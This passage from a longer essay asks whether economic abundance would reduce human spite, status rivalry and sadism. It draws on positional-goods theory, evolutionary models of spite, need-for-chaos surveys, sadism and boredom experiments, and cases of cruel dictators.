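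Hirsch contrasted such goods with the output of what he called the material economy, where better technology lets each worker produce more. Technology can't expand the supply of such goods in the same way. Nobody can produce more paintings by the Old Masters, and a status symbol loses its appeal when everyone has one. An "undiscovered" beach stops being undiscovered once enough tourists find it, even if the sand is as white as before. Hirsch thought leadership was limited too, because people enjoy it less when they have to share it.

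The top places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic", as the economist Robert Frank put it (quoted by Tyssedal). In a town of 100 households, only ten can be among the richest ten, however rich the town becomes. If every household's income doubles, the order stays the same.

Hirsch expected positional competition to matter more as economies grew. People who have enough food, clothing and shelter start to want things that used to be out of reach, many of them positional. More bidders then push up the price of a house by the sea, and applicants spend more years in education to get the same jobs. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. He feared that conflict over who gets what would return once growth could no longer make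 everyone better off.

None of this requires ill will. Tyssedal points out that a fixed supply is enough to cause wasteful competition even if nobody cares about status. A family that loves swimming will bid against other families for a house on the shore, but would be just as happy if someone built a second shore. Technology might satisfy that family with artificial islands or a convincing virtual sea. A second shore wouldn't satisfy a family that wants the best house on the coast, because that want depends on other people having something worse.

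Several writers think Hirsch was too pessimistic. Timothy B. Lee is one of them, though his blog post *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) accepts that some goods are inherently limited. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, even sees competition for good locations as a way of spreading the benefits of growth more widely. On a smaller point, Tyssedal notes that competition for a good in nearly fixed supply is not strictly zero-sum (where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss), because a suburb can usually fit in a few more houses.

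*Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, most directly challenges the idea that people seek status more as they get richer. It accepts that further consumption may lose its appeal faster than status does, which would push richer people towards seeking status. But prices also change, and this may more than offset the effect. For instance, if everyone has more money to spend on getting ahead, each step up costs more, and some people may decide it isn't worth the money. The paper concludes that there is no reason in principle to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. There is also no reason in principle to expect less, so the hope that rivalry will fade needs other support.

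### What a rival's loss is worth

People can compete for rank by improving themselves, which harms nobody directly, or by pulling others down. To model when someone would pay to pull a rival down, suppose Ewan values his own wealth plus g times his lead over a rival, where g measures how much he cares about the lead. He can pay k dollars to destroy one dollar of the rival's money.

If Ewan spends k dollars to destroy one of his rival's dollars, his lead changes by 1 − k, because the rival loses a dollar and he loses k. His satisfaction changes by −k + g(1 − k), which is positive whenever k is below g/(1 + g). If g is 0.25, he will pay up to 20 cents to destroy a dollar. His wealth does not appear in the formula, so the most he will pay is the same whether he owns a hundred dollars or a billion.

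The Namibian herders faced exactly this price, since they could pay $1 to destroy $5. A herder with preferences like Ewan's would do so only if g was above 0.25. The ultimatum game players who gave up $1 to deny a stranger $18 would need a g of only about 0.06, though many of them were angry and may not have been thinking about rank.

For Fay, by contrast, each extra dollar of her own is worth less than the last, while every dollar her rival owns bothers her equally. Her satisfaction is ln(own wealth) − 0.001 × (rival's wealth). Giving up a small sum k lowers her satisfaction by about k divided by her wealth, so she will pay up to 0.001 times her wealth to destroy one of her rival's dollars. That limit is 10 cents when she has $100 and a dollar when she has $1,000.

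Gus is the sort of person an optimist would hope for. He values each additional dollar of his own equally and measures his lead over his rival only as a ratio. His satisfaction is own wealth + 25 × ln(own wealth ÷ rival's wealth). If the two are equally rich, he will pay up to 25/(wealth + 25) of a dollar to destroy one dollar of his rival's wealth. The table gives the highest price each of them would pay when the rival is as rich as they are.

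| | Wealth of 100 | Wealth of 1,000 | Wealth of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewan (fixed value on each dollar of lead) | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Fay (own dollars lose value, rival's don't) | $0.10 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Gus (own dollars keep value, lead matters as a proportion) | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.002 |

Gus becomes gentler as he gets richer, but his preferences are the least realistic, because most people care less about an extra dollar once they have plenty. The argument that very rich people would spend their surplus on others depends on this assumption, but it also means that a richer Fay gives up less that matters to her when she spends money on spite. Fay is an extreme case too. If she minded her rival's wealth in proportion, so that a rise from 100 to 200 bothered her as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000, then growth that enriched them both by the same proportion would not change the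 price she would pay to harm her rival. Growth reduces spite in this model only if the value people put on a rival's loss falls faster than the value they put on their own money.

Rivals have a reason to restrain each other. Suppose that Ewan and a rival just like him can each pay 10 dollars to destroy 100 of the other's dollars. If Ewan alone does it, he loses 10 dollars but gains 90 on his rival, and ends up better off by 12.5 on his own scale. If both do it, each loses 110 dollars and neither gets ahead. Both would therefore support a law against sabotage, even though each would like to break it. This holds for people who can hurt each other about equally, but a ruler whom nobody can hurt in return gains nothing from such a law.

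### When harming a competitor pays in evolution

Natural selection may have given some animals a motive like Ewan's. The biologist W. D. Hamilton suggested in 1970 that it could favour spite. By his rule, a trait spreads if R × B is greater than C, where C is the number of offspring an animal loses by having the trait, B is the number another animal gains, and R is how closely the two are related. Harm makes B negative, so a spiteful trait can spread only if R is negative too. Biologists measure R against the average for a comparison group, so it is negative when the victim is less genetically similar to the attacker than the average animal in that group is.

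In a group of five unrelated animals, each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other four, so its average similarity to the group, including itself, is 1/5. Measured against that average, its relatedness to each of the others is (0 − 1/5) ÷ (1 − 1/5), or −1/4. If it attacks one of them and the victim loses 10 offspring as a result, R × B is −1/4 × −10, or 2.5, and natural selection favors the attack as long as the attacker loses fewer than 2.5 offspring. In a group of 101, relatedness is only −1/100, so selection favors the same attack only if the attacker loses fewer than 0.1 offspring.

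Counting places gives the same answer and makes the reason clearer. Suppose the five animals compete for a fixed number of places to raise young. If the victim of an attack loses 10 places and the attacker loses C, all five animals then share the 10 + C freed places equally. The attacker gets back (10 + C)/5, which is more than the C it lost as long as C is below 2.5.

An animal that attacks a neighbour ends up with more surviving young than if it had left the neighbour alone, provided it loses less from the attack than it gains from the neighbour's loss. Many biologists therefore call this behaviour selfish. Andy Gardner and Stuart West are among those who argue that true spite, which leaves the attacker with fewer descendants of its own, can evolve only if the attacker singles out animals less related to it than the rest, so that its relatives benefit.

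In both cases, harming rivals brings the most benefit when competition is local. If the places an animal frees by harming rivals go to distant strangers, neither it nor its relatives gain much. Male fig wasps compete for the females inside a single fig, and they fight much more fiercely when the fig contains fewer males. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, by Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, reports an experiment in which spiteful strains of bacteria did better when competition was local than when it was global.

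This makes human spite less puzzling, since our ancestors lived in small groups and often competed with the same few people for food and mates. But the theory only describes when a taste for harming neighbours would spread, so it does not show that humans inherited one. It also does not predict how people would behave when goods are plentiful, because selection might have produced either a fixed dislike of rivals or a motive that becomes active only when people notice that they are competing with someone nearby for something scarce.

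The Namibian results fit a responsive motive better, since herders on poor land were more spiteful than those on good land. But even a responsive motive might not fade in a rich world, because two colleagues who want the same promotion are in local competition even when both have plenty to eat.

### People who feel they are losing their place

Evidence about thwarted status comes mainly from political psychology. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, studied people who want to tear down the existing order and start again, using eight surveys of 10,921 participants in the United States between 2018 and 2022. One question was how strongly people agreed that they sometimes feel like "destroying beautiful things". Most people rejected such statements. In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from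 0 to 1, but a small minority agreed with many of the statements.

People who scored high on the need for chaos were more willing to spread damaging rumours about politicians of both parties, including the party they supported. They were more likely than others to say that they wanted to amuse their friends or to mobilise people against groups they disliked, and their willingness did not come from believing the rumours. Petersen and colleagues see the need for chaos as a strategy that uses destruction as a means of gaining rank, since someone near the bottom of a hierarchy may do better if it collapses.

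One survey measured how willing people were to take risks for status, how lonely they felt, and where they placed themselves on a ten-step ladder from the worst-off to the best-off people in society. People who were more willing to take risks for status had a greater need for chaos, but mainly if they also felt lonely or low on the ladder. The link disappeared among people who did not feel lonely or who put themselves near the top.

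Another survey asked 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans whether someone was taking away the place they deserved or keeping them from reaching it, and asked the same about their group. Fear of losing one's own place was the best predictor of the need for chaos. Each one-standard-deviation increase in that fear was associated with a 0.05 higher need for chaos on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.02 for the feeling of being personally held back. Worries about the group's position predicted no increase once the researchers controlled for the personal worries.

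These findings give little reason to hope that growth will end resentment, because whenever one person moves up in rank, someone else has to move down. But not every complaint about status is about rank. Black respondents reported more threats to their status than white respondents did, which Petersen and colleagues attribute partly to racism. A society could remove that grievance by ending discrimination, without putting anyone else below others.

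The surveys have serious limits. Petersen and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not follow anyone through a loss of status to see whether the need for chaos rose. People who enjoy destruction may lose friends and jobs because of it, so their low status could be a result of the need for chaos rather than its cause.

*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) gives some support to that suspicion. In the study, 817 people recruited online answered a translated questionnaire. Their need for chaos was only weakly correlated with their perceived social status (−0.10 and −0.13 on the two versions of the scale), and much more strongly with the Dark Factor (0.46 and 0.41). On the shorter version, perceived status accounts for about 1% of the variation in need for chaos, and the Dark Factor for about 21%.

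The comparison favours the persistence view, but it isn't quite fair to Petersen and colleagues. They argued that low status matters mostly for people who badly want high status, and a simple correlation across everyone can miss that. The Dark Factor questionnaire also includes a statement about wanting to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Someone who agrees with it will probably agree with statements about burning society down, so part of the correlation may come from asking similar questions twice.

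Bertrams and Krispenz also found that the questionnaire seems to measure two related motives. Some items measure enjoyment of destruction for its own sake, and others measure a wish to destroy society in order to rebuild it. People who want to rebuild might lose interest if they got a respected place in the existing order, but that would give people who simply enjoy destruction no reason to stop.

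Some people who feel thwarted go much further than spreading rumours. *Individual Differences in Personality Moderate the Effects of Perceived Group Deprivation* cites a report, based on more than 2,000 interviews and histories of foreign fighters, that names the search for status and recognition as a key reason young men join terrorist groups. This may help explain why so many recruits came from comfortable homes, where money had met their material needs but had not given them status.

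### Does growth make people less rivalrous?

Growth might still soften rivalry by changing what people believe about wealth. Someone who thinks others can get rich only at his expense has a reason to resent their success. The anthropologist George Foster found this belief among Mexican villagers in the 1960s and called it the "image of limited good". The belief is reasonable in a village with a fixed amount of land, but much less so in an economy that doubles in size every generation.

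*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023. Respondents rated how much they agreed that gains for one ethnic group, income class or trading country come at the expense of others, and that gains for non-citizens come at the expense of citizens. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into a single index of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1.

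People thought in less zero-sum terms if they, their parents or their grandparents had moved up the income ladder. Younger Americans, who grew up in a more slowly growing economy, thought in more zero-sum terms than older ones. Before 1970, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans grew 12% to 88% per decade. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from a 5% fall to a 14% rise.

Young people might think this way because they are young, so Chinoy and colleagues also used a World Values Survey question on whether "people can only get rich at the expense of others" or wealth can grow enough for everyone. Among 91,029 respondents, those whose country's economy grew faster during their first 20 years leaned less toward the zero-sum view. The researchers adjusted for age, year of birth, and lasting differences between countries.

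The effect is small. One extra percentage point of annual growth throughout childhood was associated with an answer 0.0037 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who grew up with growth of 5% a year would score about 0.02 lower than someone in the same country who grew up with none. Transformative AI might bring much faster growth, but we cannot tell from the data whether the pattern would continue, because average growth during respondents' childhoods was mostly between −5% and 5% a year.

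The result for family mobility is harder to apply to a world of plenty. Chinoy and colleagues measured mobility by asking people how their own income, and that of their parents and grandparents, compared with other households' at the time. Growth can't move every family up that ranking, even if it makes them all richer than their grandparents were. If rising in rank is what reduces zero-sum thinking, abundance can't give everyone that experience. But the rankings are people's own judgements, so more families might feel they had risen in a fast-growing economy.

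Zero-sum beliefs can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Americans who grew up in counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 hold slightly more zero-sum beliefs today, even after controlling for race and for whether respondents had enslaved ancestors. If beliefs can last for five or six generations, people in an abundant economy might go on resenting each other's gains long after those gains had stopped harming them.

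A person can also hold a zero-sum belief without being spiteful. In the American survey, the belief correlated with support for affirmative action, taxing the rich and restricting immigration, and a person can favour any of these without wanting anyone to suffer. Growth could correct the belief that wealth is zero-sum and still leave spite over rank untouched, because rank is zero-sum.

### When people no longer need each other

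A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* feared that abundance would make rivalry worse, because people now cooperate largely to get things they lack. If they lacked very little, they would have less reason to cooperate and might turn to petty contests for status or treat politics as a hobby, as many already do on social media. The commenter thought that growth helps at first by showing people that they can gain together, but that this benefit fades as people get used to growth. The bitter politics of the United States, a very rich country, seemed to fit this view.

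Althaus partly agreed, but suggested that inequality and weak safety nets may be to blame. If so, rich countries with generous safety nets should have calmer politics, whereas the commenter's account implies that politics there should become more bitter as people have fewer material worries. America's two most zealous groups live comfortably, which fits the commenter's account better, but that is evidence from only one country.

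The commenter's argument can also be stated in terms of what it costs to harm someone. A baker who ruins the miller next door has to find flour elsewhere, so k, the cost to the baker of destroying a dollar of the miller's money, includes the trade he loses. If machines supply both households with bread, that part of the cost disappears. Machines might also make harming others relatively more attractive by closing off peaceful ways to get ahead, since someone who cannot outperform a machine at any job cannot gain status by working harder.

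### More ladders

The commenter suggested building institutions that let people express tribal instincts harmlessly, such as sports fandom. A more general reply is that a society can have many rankings. Each ranking has only one first place, but people can always create more rankings. A thousand people who all compete for wealth have one winner, but they could have a hundred if they divided themselves among a hundred choirs, chess clubs and online games. People freed from work would have time for more of these pursuits, and those who did badly at one could try another.

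Petersen and colleagues' results give this idea some support. They found that wanting status was associated with a need for chaos only among people who felt lonely or near the bottom of the social ladder. A club can offer such people both company and a respected place, but nobody has tested whether joining one makes them less destructive.

Creating more clubs and contests would probably satisfy the desire for some kinds of status better than others. Petersen and colleagues distinguish prestige, which people earn by being good at something that others value, from dominance, which they get by frightening others. More clubs can give more people prestige, because the best singer in a choir doesn't lower the standing of the best chess player. Dominance is harder to provide this way because it requires people who submit, and few would join a club where they are bullied. Political power is even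 harder to multiply because a country has only one government, and the people who most want to control it are unlikely to accept winning a contest as a substitute.

Rivals also compete more directly in small rankings. By Hamilton's calculations, harming one competitor can make up for a much larger loss to oneself in a group of five than in a group of 101. The same may be true of a small club, where ruining one rival can move a member from second place to first. For members who start to lose, leaving is a better option than sabotage if they can do it easily, but those who have built their whole lives around one ranking may not be able to.

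## Pleasure in cruelty as a lasting trait

Some people hurt strangers they have never competed with. For example, some internet trolls send flashing images to people with epilepsy, hoping to set off a seizure. Buhler lists this among the everyday acts that are hard to explain without some sadism. The troll gains no money or safety, and no rank except perhaps among other trolls. If he does it because he enjoys the suffering itself, abundance would not give him a reason to stop.

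The persistence view is right about sadism only if people differ in how much they enjoy cruelty, the differences last for years, and they remain when living conditions change. Researchers have fairly good evidence that people differ, some evidence that the differences last, and very little evidence about how a change in conditions would affect them.

### Measuring a taste for cruelty

Most researchers measure dark traits by asking people to rate statements about themselves. The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, for example, has ten statements, including "Hurting people is exciting". Clinicians who assess psychopathy often use a 20-item checklist instead. Some items cover cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and others cover impulsiveness and anger. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who score high on cruelty but low on impulsiveness, because their self-control keeps them out of prison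 and therefore out of many studies.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the method. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples of adults from Western countries and estimated that about 4.5% of people are psychopathic. When they used only studies based on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the estimate fell to 1.2%.

A clever person can also lie on a questionnaire, and acquaintances do not reliably notice. Malesza and Kaczmarek (2020) asked 266 people at two German universities to rate themselves and to have three acquaintances rate them. Self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings correlated at 0.46 for callousness but only 0.16 for the exploitative side of narcissism.

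Even honest answers may not reveal sadism. Buhler's doubt about the bullfight crowd also applies to statements such as "Watching a fist-fight excites me", which a boxing fan may accept without enjoying anyone's pain. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, participants read short stories in which someone suffers emotional harm. Scores on an established measure of everyday sadism correlated at 0.37 with willingness to inflict similar harm, but at only 0.13 with feeling good about it. A newer scale that focuses on the emotion predicted pleasure better. Some of the "sadists" in older studies may therefore be people who don't mind hurting others but don't particularly enjoy it.

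Bodily reactions are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* reports that people with high sadism scores startle less than others, and that unpleasant pictures strengthen their reaction less. This suggests that the questionnaires detect a real difference between people, but it doesn't show that the difference is inborn, since years of exposure to violence might also dull the reflex.

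### Bugs and noise

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether questionnaire answers predict cruel behaviour. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and let each student choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, each in a cup labelled with its name (Muffin, Ike or Tootsie). The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

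Nineteen students chose to kill bugs and another 19 chose to help kill them. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on sadism had about twice the odds of making a crueller choice, after the researchers controlled for the other dark traits, sex and fear of bugs. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the result was not statistically significant without the controls for sex and fear of bugs.

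Students with high sadism scores reported more pleasure after killing bugs than after doing something else, while killing made no difference to the pleasure reported by students with low scores. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that sadists enjoy cruelty, but the pleasure score averaged ratings of "happy", "excited" and "aroused", and the last two could also describe agitation.

High scorers also tended to report less pleasure overall, though this could easily be due to chance. Buckels and colleagues suggest that sadists may use cruelty to make up for a low mood. If so, the conditions view could be partly right even for sadists, because a world that gave them other sources of joy might weaken their appetite for cruelty.

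In a second experiment, 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Whoever won a round could blast the loser with unpleasant noise, but the opponent always chose not to, so the students had nothing to avenge. When blasting took no effort, students with higher sadism scores blasted harder (a correlation of 0.57), and so did those who scored higher on psychopathy (0.62) and narcissism (0.39).

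Other students had to earn each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense. Sadism was the only dark trait that clearly predicted how often they did this chore (0.40, compared with 0.22 for psychopathy). Doing tedious work to hurt a stranger is spiteful as well as sadistic. However, this part of the experiment had at most 39 students, and once the researchers controlled for the other dark traits, a link as strong as sadism's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

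Scarcity and threat do not easily explain this behaviour, since the victims had not provoked the students, who gained nothing by hurting them. But Buckels and colleagues did not follow the students over time. A student having a bad month might have scored high on sadism and delivered loud blasts of noise in the same session, but done neither a year later.

Circumstances also affect how people treat a victim. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes experiments in which people became less aggressive after learning that they shared a first name or birthday with the other person. In another bug-killing study, people who felt more similar to the bugs killed fewer of them. A society could therefore reduce cruelty by making strangers seem more alike, even if people's dispositions did not change.

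### Willing to go to hell

Surveys suggest that many people want someone to suffer. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024) used answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item questionnaire on the Dark Factor. About one in six agreed (10.3%) or strongly agreed (6.4%) that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Just over a fifth said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two.

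The statement about hell does not mention pleasure, and it leaves respondents to decide who "some people" are. One respondent may think of a man who abused her, and another of anyone nearby. The questionnaire uses the statement to measure a trait that involves resentment and making excuses for one's own immoral impulses, not to measure sadism.

Answers to another statement suggest that many of these respondents are not sadists. Only 11.8% of the sample denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at least 5% of the sample would like to make some people suffer but did not deny that they would feel this discomfort. Those answers fit a grudge or a wish for punishment better than a taste for cruelty.

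The sacrifice in the statement is also imaginary. Someone who doesn't believe in hell gives up nothing by agreeing to go there. For a believer it means endless torment, and it is hard to imagine one person in six accepting that if the choice were real. Perhaps 4% of people answer carelessly or as a joke, while others hide wishes they are ashamed of. The 16.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people are sadists, but it suggests that wanting someone to suffer is far from rare.

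### How long dark traits last

A trait can be stable in two senses. Its average level in a population may stay the same as people age, or individuals may keep their rank even if everyone changes. Children's height is stable only in the second sense, because they all grow, but the tallest child in a class at eight is usually still among the tallest at 16.

The average levels of most dark traits change with age. In *The unfolding dark side*, Klimstra, Jeronimus and colleagues compared 4,292 people of different ages and followed a group of 325 over time. They found that manipulativeness, callousness and self-centredness increase during adolescence and decline during adulthood. In a four-year study by other researchers of more than 5,000 people aged 22 to 46, Machiavellianism and psychopathy declined, while narcissism stayed about the same. *Younger adults show higher levels of Machiavellianism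 and psychopathy* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that found the same pattern across age groups.

Comparisons between age groups can mislead because older people also grew up in different times. In many countries they grew up poorer, so if upbringing explained why they are less ruthless, it would mean growing up richer makes people more ruthless. The studies that followed the same people over time make ageing the more likely explanation. They also show that adults can change, even if slowly.

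The evidence that people keep their rank on the trait relative to others is less direct. Althaus and Baumann rely on a study by Obradović and colleagues (2007), which followed callousness in boys from childhood into adolescence. The study cannot show how stable the trait is between 30 and 60, when people are more likely to hold power.

None of these studies measured sadism itself. Callousness is probably a reasonable substitute, since *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a systematic review, finds that coldness and lack of remorse predict sadism better than impulsiveness does. But a callous person may be indifferent to suffering without enjoying it, and pleasure in cruelty could fade or grow with age while indifference stayed the same.

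### What twins can show

Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from their genes. Suppose identical twins' scores on a trait correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Researchers usually double the difference to get a rough estimate of heritability, here 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores.

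Vernon and colleagues (2008) studied twins' scores on three traits and found that genes influenced narcissism, psychopathy and, to a lesser extent, Machiavellianism. Althaus and Baumann rely on this study, but it did not include sadism, so it supports the claim about pleasure in cruelty only to the extent that sadism resembles those traits.

Even a high heritability would not show that a trait will survive a change in surroundings. Suppose three people in a dangerous country have genes that would give them sadism scores of 10, 20 and 30 in peacetime. Fear adds 15 points to each, so they score 25, 35 and 45. Because everyone is equally afraid, all the differences between them come from their genes, and heritability is 100%. If peace removes the fear, each score falls by 15 points, but heritability is still 100%.

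Genes can also work through surroundings. A boy born fearless may join a violent gang, and the gang may teach him to enjoy hurting people. His identical twin is likely to be fearless too and join the same gang. A twin study would count their similarity as genetic, even though neither would have learned cruelty in a town without gangs.

In the example of the three people, the person with the highest score in wartime still has the highest score in peacetime. If that person becomes a dictator, a lower average among everyone else does little to protect his victims. Better conditions would help only if they lowered the most extreme scores too, and twin studies of today's population cannot show whether they would.

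### An old appetite or an acquired taste

Whether peace would reduce sadism depends partly on why people enjoy cruelty. The psychologist Victor Nell (2006) traced this enjoyment to predation. Ancestral hunters who found the chase, the struggle and the blood exciting would have had more reason to persist than those who found them upsetting. According to Nell, people later came to feel the same excitement when hurting each other, because cruelty helped them gain and keep power. On this account, most people inherit some capacity to enjoy cruelty, at least as spectators.

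Roy Baumeister and Keith Campbell (1999) argued that people learn to enjoy cruelty through practice. In their account, the body counters a strong feeling with an opposite one that restores balance. Someone who hurts another person for the first time usually feels distress, followed by pleasant relief. With repetition, the distress weakens and the pleasure grows, much as a nervous parachutist comes to love jumping. Eventually the person may hurt others for the pleasure alone, and may need to commit worse acts to get the same effect.

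The two accounts lead to different predictions about a peaceful society. If Nell is right, several generations of peace would leave the appetite for cruelty almost intact, because the genes behind it would hardly change in that time. People would satisfy it with violent films and brutal sports, and many would discover it quickly if a war began. If Baumeister and Campbell are right, few people would ever take the first steps toward acquiring a taste for cruelty, so sadism should become rarer with each generation. Those who had already acquired the taste would keep it, at least for a while.

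Simulated cruelty provides a sharper test of whether people have a fixed appetite for cruelty or acquire the taste through practice. A game with realistic victims might harmlessly satisfy a fixed appetite, but if the taste is acquired, the game might teach it to people who would otherwise never have learned it. Buhler cites a study by Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2017) in which people who repeatedly played violent video games became more sadistic over time. This fits the acquired-taste account better, though people who were already becoming more sadistic may also have chosen more violent games.

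A rich world could simulate victims far more convincingly than today's games do, but many sadists might still want real ones. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) found that sadistic people's pleasure in aggression depended on believing the target had suffered.

Evidence from war also fits the idea that practice matters. Researchers interviewed 95 former fighters in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that those who had committed more kinds of violence, or more of it, tended to have a stronger appetite for violence. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* reports a follow-up study with former fighters in Burundi. Such interviews can't show that offending "promotes" this appetite, as the title claims, because men who enjoyed violence from the start would also have committed more of it.

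Experiments can settle what comes first. Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?*, from a psychology textbook, describes one in which participants thought they were killing bugs, and those who began by killing five went on to kill more than others did. The textbook attributes this to self-justification, in which people kill more to convince themselves that the first killings were acceptable. Self-justification could start someone on the path that Baumeister and Campbell describe, but it does not require pleasure.

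The accounts can also be combined. *Psychopathy and Sadism* discusses a model by the psychologist James Blair in which people who react weakly to others' fear can more easily learn to enjoy harming them. Most people would find their first act of cruelty too distressing to repeat, but someone born with a weak reaction would have less distress to overcome. If this is right, peace would keep many potential sadists from developing a taste for cruelty, but they could still develop it if someone gave them power over others.

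### Boredom when nobody has to work

If machines did all the work, people would have a lot of spare time, and some might turn cruel out of boredom. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) reports nine sets of studies on whether boredom makes people cruel.

In surveys of 1,780 people in the United States, Germany and Denmark, those who were often bored reported more sadistic tendencies. Soldiers who had been more bored during their service reported more sadistic behaviour towards other soldiers, and parents who felt bored while looking after their children were more likely to admit enjoying hurting or mocking them. A later paper, *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023), found a correlation of 0.36 between boredom and sadism among 1,038 pupils aged 10 to 18. That is substantial for this kind of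 research, but boredom would account for only about 13% of the differences in sadism between pupils. Sadistic people may also simply get bored more easily.

*People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) describes an experiment testing whether boredom causes cruelty. The 129 participants handed in their phones and sat in a cubicle to watch a 20-minute film. Some saw a documentary about the Alps, and others saw only a waterfall. Each cubicle also held a coffee grinder and three maggots with names, and participants could grind up the maggots if they wished. (As in the earlier experiment, the machine did not really harm them.) Only 13 people did so, 12 of whom were watching the waterfall. If the two groups were equally large and boredom had no effect, at least 12 of the 13 would come from the waterfall group in fewer than one in 500 experiments. Boredom clearly made people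 more likely to use the grinder, though most of the bored participants did not use it.

In online experiments, participants could change the pay of someone they believed was another participant. When they could either raise or cut it, boredom led to more cuts only among people who already scored high on sadism. When they could only cut it or leave it alone, boredom led to more cuts even among those with the lowest scores. The last study suggested that the bored participants who made cuts were looking for novelty and excitement.

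Bored people seem to want almost any strong sensation. Young notes that they will even give themselves electric shocks. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals a disturbing side effect of boredom*, participants who had to write the same word over and over chose to hear a recording of a screaming pig more often than others did, although they could have listened to birdsong. Neither the shocks nor the recording harmed anyone else. If bored people harm others mainly for stimulation, the harm is a means to it, and a more interesting activity should remove the motive.

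Abundance would not necessarily bring cruelty. *Aggressive behavior, boredom, and protective factors among college students* defines boredom as wanting to do something satisfying but being unable to, which is different from having free time. A rich society could give people plenty to do. The danger would be greater in places where people have little to do but have power over others, such as prisons, barracks and nursing homes.

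The online experiments also support part of the persistence view. When people had a kind alternative, boredom no longer made most of them crueler, but it still did so for those with high sadism scores. If a world full of interesting things to do works the same way as the kind alternative, the people who remain cruel will mostly be those disposed to cruelty.

### Rulers who had everything

Absolute rulers have enjoyed something like personal abundance, with whatever food, comfort and entertainment their age could provide, and some were still extremely cruel. According to Althaus and Baumann, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitated what the victims went through. Hitler repeatedly chose to watch a film of his enemies being hanged.

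These cases are uncertain evidence of a lasting pleasure in cruelty. Dictators benefit from terror, and they can spread it by making families watch. The men in Hitler's film had tried to kill him, so he may have been enjoying revenge. Mao's imitations are hardest to explain as a means to another end, but the story comes from a hostile biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. Althaus and Baumann themselves warn that it is hard to judge the personalities of dead rulers, and that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in those who did great harm.

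Other rulers had great power and used it more gently. Althaus and Baumann think Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev governed relatively well, though they rose to power in fairly autocratic systems. Personality may explain the contrast with Stalin and Mao, but circumstances may too. Gorbachev, for example, took over an established state long after the violence that created it.

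Defenders of the conditions view can reply that even absolute rulers have had to fear being overthrown. Fear could explain why a ruler kills his rivals, but then he should become milder as his position improves. Stalin began the Great Terror after he had defeated his main rivals, and Mao began the Cultural Revolution 17 years after taking power. Both may still have felt threatened, however, and a lifetime of plotting could make a man suspicious no matter how secure he was.

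Selection is another possible explanation. Someone who shrinks from violence is unlikely to win a revolution or a succession struggle, so dictators are probably more ruthless than other people before they ever live in luxury. Even democratic politics may select for dark traits. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a short questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments, and the candidates' Dark Factor scores were 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than those of German students. Many dictators had also spent years ordering or committing violence before they took power, long enough to come to enjoy it.

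Because of selection, dictators are weak evidence of how ordinary people would behave if they became rich. But selection does not explain why luxury failed to make these men kinder. If anything, it makes the persistence view more worrying, because the people most likely to gain power may be those whom comfort changes least.

Rulers who inherited power would be a better test, because they did not have to fight for it and many grew up in luxury. Althaus and Baumann count Kim Jong-il, who succeeded his father as ruler of North Korea, among the dictators with malevolent traits. His case suggests a privileged upbringing does not reliably prevent cruelty. But he also had power to lose, and he had grown up watching how his father kept it.

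## Changing cruel dispositions by therapy, drugs or genetic selection

Luxury did not make Stalin or Mao less cruel, but a treatment that acted directly on their motives might have. Philosophers use the term "moral enhancement" for changing people's motives in this way so that they act better towards others. It might reduce sadism that persists despite wealth and safety.

Researchers have tried drugs, psychotherapy, brain stimulation and exercises in kindness, mostly to reduce impulsive aggression or coldness towards others. The main trials did not measure whether participants came to enjoy cruelty less.

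### The price of a stranger's pain

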